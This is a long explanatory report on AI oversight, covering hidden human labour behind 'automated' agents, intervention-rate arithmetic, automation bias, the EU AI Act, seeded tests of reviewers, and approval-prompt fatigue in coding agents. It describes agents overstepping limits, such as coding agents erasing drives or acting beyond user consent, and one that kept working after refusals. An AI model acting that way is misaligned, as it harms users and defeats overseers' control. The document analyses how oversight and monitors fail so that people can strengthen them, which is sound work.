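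The order also objected to Presto's reports of 95% "non-intervention". A company can easily reach such a figure if it counts only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, because an order that someone in Manila types in then counts as automated.

### The intervention rate and its denominator

The intervention rate is the share of tasks in which a person corrects, completes or takes over the agent's work. It has to include interventions by employees of the vendor and its subcontractors as well as by the operator's staff. An employee who only approves a correct $64 payment has not intervened.

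Suppose the refund agent receives 10,000 cases in a month (all figures here are invented). It hands 2,000 of them to staff in its first step and accepts the other 8,000, which take five steps each, or 40,000 steps in all. In 1,200 of the accepted cases, a contractor at the vendor corrects one step. The vendor can then choose among three rates:

| Denominator | Calculation | Intervention rate | Possible sales claim |
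|---|---|---|---|
| All cases received | (2,000 + 1,200) ÷ 10,000 | 32% | "68% automated" |
| Cases the agent accepted | 1,200 ÷ 8,000 | 15% | "85% automated" |
| Steps in accepted cases | 1,200 ÷ 40,000 | 3% | "97% automated" |

All three rates are correct. The rate per step helps an engineer find where the agent gets stuck. The rate over accepted cases shows how well the agent recognises work it can do. The shop needs the rate over all cases to plan its staffing and judge what it has bought, because customers whose cases the agent declines still expect an answer.

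The rate of human intervention per step understates the share of tasks that need a person, especially when tasks are long. If each step has an independent chance *q* of needing a person, the share of tasks that need one at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps. With *q* at 3%, 14% of five-step tasks and 46% of twenty-step tasks need a person at least once.

Vendors can also shrink the denominator by excluding cases afterwards. Saniger's answer, as the SEC quotes it, covered "the automation piece only". He excluded credit card failures and out-of-stock products, and assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". Some exclusions are reasonable, since no agent can buy a product that has sold out. But the customer still doesn't get the product, and the investor had asked about the rate "today", not the rate for a hypothetical user base. If the SEC's allegation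 is true, no choice of denominator could have produced 93%.

The shop can avoid the argument by asking for the number of cases received, accepted and excluded, the reason for each exclusion, and the number of cases in which anyone entered or changed something. It can then calculate whichever rate it needs.

### Signs an operator can check

An operator can seldom see the vendor's staff schedule, but human work tends to leave traces elsewhere. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation.

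| Sign | Why it suggests hidden labour | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies slow down at night, at weekends or on public holidays | Fewer people are at work | The shop's own approver has gone home, or the payment service processes orders in batches |
| The vendor's list of subcontractors includes a call-centre or outsourcing firm | Its staff may handle cases | The firm answers the vendor's own support line, or labels old conversations for tests |
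| The trace jumps from a failed search to a finished refund, with no model output in between | Somebody worked outside the harness | The log lost an entry, or the vendor withholds the model's reasoning |
| The contract lets the vendor use "personnel" to complete tasks, or requires notice before busy periods | Capacity depends on staffing | The clause covers installation and support, or the vendor has to reserve computing capacity |

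The shop can often separate the two explanations. It can time only cases that need no payment, such as questions about the returns policy, because these don't involve its own approver. If they also take 40 seconds at noon and 20 minutes at midnight, the approver is not the cause. If the trace has a gap, the payment service's record should show whether the refund request came from the harness's account or a person's login. Similar response times at all hours are by themselves weak evidence that no people are doing the work, since a call centre that works in shifts can answer at any time.

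A sudden burst of work is harder for people to absorb. The shop could agree on a test with the vendor without setting a time, then send 300 invented cases within ten minutes. If each case takes a contractor four minutes, a team of 40 needs half an hour to clear them. Software that runs cases in parallel might finish them all in little more time than it needs for one. A cap on simultaneous model calls would also create a queue, but that queue would be about the same length at any hour, while a queue for contractors would depend on how many were working.

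The VIP list in the Nate complaint is a reason to run some tests from accounts that the vendor can't connect with the buyer. A vendor with something to hide would assign its best people to demonstrations and named trial accounts. The shop should also ask the vendor in writing whether anyone outside the shop's own staff saw or changed any of, say, 50 listed cases. An honest vendor can answer that quickly, and a false answer about specific cases is much harder to explain away later than a slide that says "fully automated".

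### When a human fallback is worth having

A company may have good reasons to have people do some of its agent's work. If an insurance company hangs up on every AI caller, a better agent won't get through either, but a person might, and the customer wants the problem solved. People can also raise the service's completion rate. If the refund agent completes 80% of cases alone and contractors complete 95% of the rest, the service completes 99% overall (these figures are also invented).

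A large human share may also be temporary. According to Shivam, experienced operators supervised Duplex in real time whenever Google taught it a new kind of task, until it performed well enough. A vendor could do the same with a new customer's refund policy, and the shop would see the intervention rate fall from month to month. If the rate stays level for a year, the contractors are a permanent part of the product.

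The 99% completion rate depends on contractors continuing to handle the cases the agent fails. If the vendor saves money by having them take only half of those cases, the rate drops to 89.5%, even though the model and harness are the same. The shop's regression tests might detect the drop, but anyone looking for a change in the software wouldn't find the cause.

Unlike software, such a service also needs more workers as its volume grows. At six minutes each, the 2,000 failed cases in a month of 10,000 take 200 hours of work. If the volume triples in December, the vendor needs 600 hours and has to find the people in time. Prosecutors say Saniger ordered the bots at Nate as the busy holiday season approached. The vendor also has to pay the contractors, so a price that looks generous for software may not last.

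The main effect on customers is on their privacy. The woman with the kettle has given her name, her address and a photograph of her kitchen to what she thinks is a program, and a contractor in another country may be reading them. The shop can tell her only if it knows this itself, and it may want to limit what the contractor's screen shows. Some agents avoid the problem by returning the task to the user. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent launched in 2025, could hand control back when it got stuck. The user then has to spend time on the task, but no contractor sees the data.

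## What separates real human oversight from nominal oversight

A vendor's claim that a human approves every refund its agent issues means only that someone signs off on each one. Oversight is real when people can notice a bad action and change the outcome, and measurements show that they do. Oversight that exists in a document or an interface but seldom changes what the agent does is nominal.

### Six conditions

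An employee who approves an agent's refunds can stop a bad one only if she sees the relevant facts. A prompt that reads "$164: approve?" gives her no reason to refuse. A summary written by the agent is little better, because it may repeat the agent's mistake. She needs the order record from the shop's own database.

The reviewer also has to understand what she sees. If she doesn't know that the 30-day refund period starts at delivery, she can look at the right date and still approve a payment by mistake.

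The reviewer also needs enough time. Suppose she takes a minute to open an order, check the policy and look at the photograph. If 120 requests arrive every hour, she has 30 seconds for each and must skip something.

A reviewer can't stop an agent's mistake unless she has the authority to refuse the action. If only her manager can block a refund and he is away, the payment goes through despite her doubts.

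Refusing must also carry no penalty. The shop penalizes refusal, even unintentionally, if approving takes one click and refusing takes a five-minute form, especially if it also sets a target for cases per hour.

Finally, the overseer has to act before the harm is irreversible. This is harder with agents than with chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. If an agent deletes customer records that have no backup, the overseer can't recover them by refusing the action afterwards.

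An operator can check most of these conditions by watching a reviewer work for a morning, but many don't. An organisational chart shows at best who has authority, yet according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that have to document human oversight tend to point to one and assume that is enough.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records. Cigna used a simple matching program called PXDX, not an AI agent, to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

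Cigna's reviewers had medical training, but former employees said the reviewers did not see any patient records, and 1.2 seconds per case is too short to read one. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. After a congressional letter, a spokesperson told ProPublica that Cigna welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators. Two members of its health plans sued in California, and The Hospitalist reported that Cigna called their lawsuit "highly questionable". Several of the reporters' sources were anonymous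 former employees, but Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

The records are strong evidence that the doctors didn't review the cases individually. They don't show how many denials were wrong, since a good list could have produced mostly correct denials. Appeals don't show the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did appeal, a physician, waited seven months after his $350 blood test before an outside reviewer ruled that Cigna should pay for it.

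The refund agent has a similar gap. Its approval rule covers payments, so when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, no employee reviews the decision. The shop will find out only from customers who complain.

### Automation bias and the argument against relying on reviewers

Reviewers with the full record and enough time still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems and check less for oneself. This bias can lead to errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. An employee who approves $164 when the order record in front of her shows $64 makes an error of commission.

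In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) uses this research to argue against laws that rely on human oversight. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. His main objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.

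Studies he cites found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's output, a popular remedy, sometimes increased people's trust in recommendations that were wrong. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms, but they typically made decisions worse by detaining defendants the algorithm had recommended for release.

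Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look safe to adopt and shifts the blame for their errors to frontline staff. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names the position of those investigators. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had much control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water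 level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage largely ignored the people who had designed the control room and managed the plant.

If a shop disciplines an employee for approving an agent's request for $164 on a screen that showed only the amount, it makes her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. Disciplining her also doesn't tell the shop why the agent requested $164.

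There are good objections to Green's argument, some of them in his own article. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can verify at the time. Checking $164 against an order record is far easier. Reviewers sometimes do well even with predictions. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

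In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm when they had to record their own decision before seeing its suggestion. The shop's screen could require the employee to enter the amount due before showing the agent's figure. This takes nearly as long as handling the case by hand, so it suits large refunds or a random sample. Training helps less, since it reduces some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

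Green proposes institutional review. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and win public approval. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff use it. A shop doesn't need public approval for its refund agent, but it can meet the other requirements. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green suggests leaving it mostly or wholly to the algorithm, and warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. A $20 refund under a clear policy may well qualify.

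An opinion piece in the Observer recommends naming one accountable person for each deployed system, with the authority to change it or shut it down. This puts responsibility on somebody who can fix the cause of an error. Without access to the system's traces, that person would take the blame for errors they couldn't control, just as more junior staff would have.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

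- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

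The two articles cover understanding and authority explicitly. Neither sets a minimum time per case, forbids penalties for refusing, or requires a particular catch rate (the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual meets this requirement, but the studies Green cites suggest that a warning would change little.

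A system is high-risk under the Act if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as certain toys and medical devices (Annex I lists the product laws). It is also high-risk if it serves a listed purpose in one of the eight areas of Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* explains. An online shop's refund agent would normally not be high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably would be. IAPP warns that saying "It is just a chatbot" is no substitute for a legal analysis.

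None of these oversight duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until the duties apply, a vendor that advertises "Article 14 compliance" is claiming to meet requirements that no regulator is enforcing.

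### Why an approval rate proves little

A shop that wants evidence of oversight may start with the approval rate, because the software already records it. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 refund requests are bad (an invented figure, like the rest of the numbers below), and compare three reviewers:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad refunds stopped | Good refunds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the 30 bad requests | 97% | 30 | 0 |
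| Refuses 30 requests at random | 97% | About 1 | About 29 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If 30 of 1,000 refunds are bad, a reviewer who rejects 30 at random can expect to stop 0.9 of the bad ones (30 × 30 ÷ 1,000), and has a 40% chance of stopping none. Her approval rate is the same as that of a perfect reviewer, who rejects only the 30 bad refunds. A 100% approval rate is also ambiguous, since it would be correct if the agent made no mistakes.

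Green reports that guidance from European and British data protection bodies treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. A reviewer who disagreed at random would do as well on that test as one who disagreed only when the system was wrong. Similarly, reviewers who are given a quota of refusals will meet it, but they won't necessarily refuse the right cases.

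The catch rate is more useful, but ordinary records don't contain it because they don't show how many bad refunds the reviewers missed. An experienced employee could recheck 500 approved requests, but that takes a lot of work, and if about 3% of them are bad, she will find only about 15 errors.

### A seeded test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible checks, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works.

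 A seeded test is a fairly cheap version of the experiments that this 2025 position paper envisages. The shop places known errors among its reviewers' ordinary cases and counts how many they stop. With four reviewers and 40 errors, it would work as follows:

1. Choose realistic errors. The shop takes them from its trial and from past complaints, such as a wrong amount or a second refund for the same order. A request for $6,400 would be too easy to catch and would inflate the result.
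2. Make them harmless. Each seeded request uses an invented customer and order, and the payment service blocks it whatever the reviewer decides. An engineer tests the block before the first request goes out.
3. Hide them among normal cases. The shop spreads the 40 errors over two weeks and 2,000 real requests. They look the same on screen as any other request, and they are rare enough that reviewers don't start expecting them.
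4. Record catches and false alarms. A reviewer who refuses everything catches all 40 errors, so the shop also counts how many sound requests the reviewers refuse.
5. Repeat the test late in a shift. Half of the errors appear in the first two hours and half in the last two.

Suppose the reviewers catch 6 of the 40 bad cases. Their catch rate is 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 7% to 29%. If 30 of every 1,000 real requests are bad and equally hard to spot, about 21 to 28 of them would get through. Forty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to rule out the claim that the reviewers stop most errors.

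Suppose also that the reviewers refuse 2% of the sound requests. People who refused at random would have the same catch rate as false alarm rate, so these reviewers do notice something. Sorting the errors by type shows what they notice:

| Seeded error | Caught | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above the price paid | 5 of 10 | Both figures |
| Delivery more than 30 days ago | 1 of 10 | The delivery date, but not the number of days |
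| Second refund for the same order | 0 of 10 | No earlier refunds |
| Photograph of a different product | 0 of 10 | No photograph |

Nobody could have caught the last 20 errors from the screen, so training the reviewers would not help. The shop should add the photograph to the screen and use ordinary code to check for late claims and duplicate refunds. For the five missed amounts, the reviewers had both figures in front of them. Automation bias or haste could explain those misses, and the shop can investigate by repeating the test with more time for reviewers or by asking them to enter the amount themselves.

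If five of the six catches came early in the shift and one came late, the shop should run more late cases before it blames fatigue and changes anyone's hours. A split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time even if fatigue made no difference.

If the catch rate is still around 15% after these repairs, the shop should stop counting human approval as a safeguard and lower the amount the agent can pay.

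### Consent and what to tell reviewers

A seeded test deceives reviewers about some of their cases and measures their performance, so their employer should tell them beforehand that seeded errors will appear, what it will record and who will see the results. It should not tell them when the errors will appear or what they look like. The announcement may make reviewers more careful, which would inflate the result of a single test. If the tests continue all year, the extra care becomes part of normal work, and the measured catch rate should be closer to the everyday one.

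An employee can't easily say no to her manager, so her consent to the test means little unless she can decline without penalty. But if reviewers who expect to do badly drop out, the measured catch rate will be too high, so the shop should report how many declined. It could also agree on the rules with staff representatives, which local employment law may require anyway. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but it would be appropriate to inform them before the test too.

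The shop shouldn't use the results to discipline individuals. With four reviewers, each sees only about ten seeded errors, and someone who catches five of ten could have a true catch rate from 24% to 76%. Punishing misses would also teach reviewers to refuse whenever they are unsure, and customers with cracked kettles would wait longer for their money. The shop can instead publish the group's result and show each reviewer her own missed cases privately, soon after the test. She may be able to explain why she approved them, for instance because the order record took 20 seconds to load and she had stopped opening it.

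## Approval prompts before an action

The check on the refund agent's payments is an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. Coding agents depend on these prompts even more, since a programmer using one may have to answer dozens or hundreds a day. Most of the evidence on whether prompts work therefore comes from programming.

### From proposal to action

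An approval prompt involves five stages, and the person who answers can lose information at each.

When an agent proposes an action that needs approval, the harness passes on the tool's name and the action's details, such as a payment of $64, but usually not the steps that led there. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an outside auditor only summary totals. Earlier in the run, the agent copied raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and now it asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the history shows that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

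A rule then determines whether to ask the user. In coding agents, the rule typically compares the text of a command with a list of patterns. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, count about 150 such default rules in Claude Code, 120 in Codex and 10 in OpenCode. Because these rules match a command's wording and not its effect, they can trigger a prompt for a harmless command and none for a harmful one. The shop would have the same problem with a rule to ask about every payment above $50, because the rule doesn't check whether the customer has already been refunded.

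Next, the person sees a summary or a command. Most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and some ask only whether to allow the action. A raw command can contain very little useful information. For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` shows that a script will run but not what is in it. In another case that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex asked him to approve a line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. A programmer can work out what that code does, but probably not in the second or two that people spend on a routine prompt.

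The user can often apply their answer to one action or to all similar ones. The same Codex prompt included an option to skip future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who chooses it has considered a one-word change to one file, but the permission can cover later edits to quite different files.

The facts may have changed by the time an approved action runs. While a refund request waits ten minutes for an answer, another employee may refund the same order by hand. Hossain and colleagues recommend a second check whenever the details change after the review.

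A "deny" button also doesn't indicate whether the person objects to one action or to the whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a programmer who had refused several of Codex's requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals.

### Anthropic's experiment

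Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine approval prompts. The best-known measurement comes from Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). In auto mode, a language model reviews the agent's proposed actions in place of the user and blocks any it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

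Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

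Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the testers or auto mode rejected would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, which makes them a poor backup, at least under these conditions.

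The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic added data on how customers use Claude Code. They approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier company post gave 93%) but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many have also switched off some of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who have written a rule. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of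 interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

### What the figures support

With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is fairly small, and the 95% Wilson interval around 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%. It is much less certain that people at work behave like these testers.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose only copy of a month's work is on the machine might read the prompts more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated might also read more carefully than usual, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

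Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the researchers chose when to show the command, or how many testers had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it. If fast clickers were more likely than careful readers to reach the fiftieth prompt, some of the fall from 17% to 5% is due to that difference rather than to fatigue.

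The announcement gives no false alarm rates for the experiment either, so a reader can't tell how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked. "Clearly dangerous" commands should also be the easiest for an automated check to detect. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a test of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the interval around that figure is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

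Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, and customers who don't have to answer prompts can leave the product running for longer. The company also chose the commands, the comparison and when to publish, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. Its comparison of real sessions needs even more caution. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work, the sample included only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

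The usage data are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look. As with the shop's reviewers, a high approval rate proves little, and Anthropic concedes that most of the commands are probably harmless. The 39% doesn't show that people are good at catching dangerous plans either, because users may reject a plan when they prefer another design, and nobody tested them with deliberately bad plans. The allow-rules are stronger evidence, because a user who permits every Python program has plainly given up on reviewing them one at a time.

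Outside reactions have been mixed. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, presented as the first independent evaluation of auto mode, found a significantly higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported. Its tasks were harder than ordinary work because they deliberately left the extent of the user's permission unclear, and it tested auto mode's check rather than the people who answer approval prompts.

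No direct replication of the experiment with people seems to have appeared. The nearest comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the task. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. Hossain and colleagues' experiment also had a group of 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description.

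| Study | Bad requests per person | Share that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Yan's prompts were in plain language, and neither of the smaller studies lasted long enough for anyone to answer 50 prompts. But bad requests were common in both smaller studies, which gives people a reason to keep looking, and such requests are rare in real work. If 3% of the refund agent's requests are bad (an invented figure), the shop's reviewers are in a similar position to Anthropic's testers, and a seeded test would show how similar.

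### What programmers and damage reports add

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they make these decisions, then turned the recurring answers into a survey. They kept responses from 115 people, 107 of whom went on to the questions about permissions.

In a survey that allowed several answers, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Most said they look harder when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and when a request is unexpected (63.6%). One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

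Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full control of the machine (56.1%). An operator can enforce fixed limits like these in code, so they don't depend on anyone paying attention.

These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages don't describe programmers in general. People also judge their own vigilance poorly. The 47.7% who said they read carefully and the 13.6% who refused a dangerous command come from different groups, and the two figures measure different things, but the gap is a good reason not to accept "our staff read every request" as evidence.

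Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had misused files or could have. Of these, 205 come from software projects' issue trackers. In 158 of the 290 reports, somebody had suffered actual harm, such as an erased drive or lost personal documents. The rest describe demonstrated or possible weaknesses.

The researchers traced 105 of the 290 reports partly to the user's review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible answer. At least six involved both. The model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218, so the user's approval was often only the last of several causes.

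The collection can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody files reports about the automatically approved sessions that went well. An agent also did the first labelling of most of the reports, though the researchers labelled 100 themselves and reviewed the agent's work. But the 31 reports do show that fatigue isn't the only problem, since even a fully alert person who sees only `python3 setup.py` has to guess what the script will do.

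### A reviewer who tires

If attention runs out, asking about more actions can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, expresses this in a simple model of a reviewer:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and r(ℓ) is the probability that she stops a dangerous one. C is her capacity, the number of requests she can review before she starts to tire. The slope is the amount r(ℓ) falls with each request beyond C, and r_min is its lowest value. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she stops any dangerous request up to the 25th, but her chance of stopping one falls to 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

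Suppose the refund agent makes 200 payment requests in a day, including ten bad ones spread evenly through the day (invented figures). If the harness asks the reviewer about all 200, her average reliability is 38%, so she stops about 3.8 bad payments and 6.2 go through. If the harness instead asks about only 40 requests, chosen by a rule that catches seven of the ten bad ones, the other three go through without a prompt. But she is still fresh for most of the 40, so her average reliability is 94% and she misses only about 0.4 of the seven. In total, about 3.4 bad payments go through instead of 6.2.

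The gain depends on how many bad payments the rule finds. If it picked the 40 requests at random, they would include only two of the ten bad payments, and about eight would go through, which is worse than asking about everything. Selective asking is better in this example only if the rule finds more than four. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from another simulation with assumed fatigue, in which fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

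Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that he had labelled himself. Of these, 83 needed approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The simulated reviewer saw the actions that scored above a threshold.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if it asks about all |
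|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way and acknowledges that the advantage of selective asking follows from that assumption, so these results are not findings about real people. The formula also has no term for rest, so a modeled reviewer is as tired after a break as before it.

The assumed reviewer is also far too good. She catches every dangerous request at first and never catches fewer than 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. If fatigue caused all of their later decline, removing it would only have brought them back to 17%. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work, or they may not have recognised the dangerous requests. Either way, an operator that only cuts the number of prompts shouldn't expect a very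 high catch rate from those that remain.

Turan limits the model to decisions whose correctness is a matter of opinion. Most refunds have a right answer, so the shop can use seeded tests to measure how its reviewers' performance declines over a shift instead of assuming a curve.

### Remedies

Yan tested whether letting users set rules in advance would reduce the number of prompts. One group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the task (39.6%), compared with 59.6% in the group that had to decide on every action. Four in five of their rules were "ask", which returned the decision to a prompt, and they then approved two thirds of the bad requests they saw. Yan can't say why. Some of the group were recruited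 later and not randomly assigned, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

Rules that make a decision, such as paying a $20 refund without asking for approval if code has checked it, are more promising than rules that postpone it. Salerno and colleagues warn against deriving such rules from past clicks, because someone may have approved 50 similar requests only because they were tired.

**Approval of plans.** Some agents, including the coding agent Devin, ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. A plan describes a purpose, which is easier to judge than a line of code, and the user gets one request instead of perhaps 20. But the user approves the plan before the agent has found out the facts. A plan to "look up the order and refund the customer if the kettle was damaged" is reasonable, but it would not prevent the agent from refunding $164 for a kettle that cost less. Plan approval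 therefore works best when the harness also limits what the agent can do under the plan, such as by capping the refund at the price on the order.

**Prompts that state consequences.** Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs, each with 20 volunteers who made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
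|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last design would quote the user's restriction and add that the attachment consists of raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether arranging them helped further is uncertain. After adjustment, the last design did 7.9 points better than the one before it, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also approved slightly fewer sound requests.

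Better prompts take longer to read. If the shop's reviewers needed 17 more seconds for each of a hypothetical 8,000 payment requests a month, they would spend about 38 more hours a month reading. The statement of consequences also has to come from recorded events, because a statement based on the agent's own account would repeat the agent's mistakes in more convincing words. Nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests still got through in a study where half the requests were unsafe.

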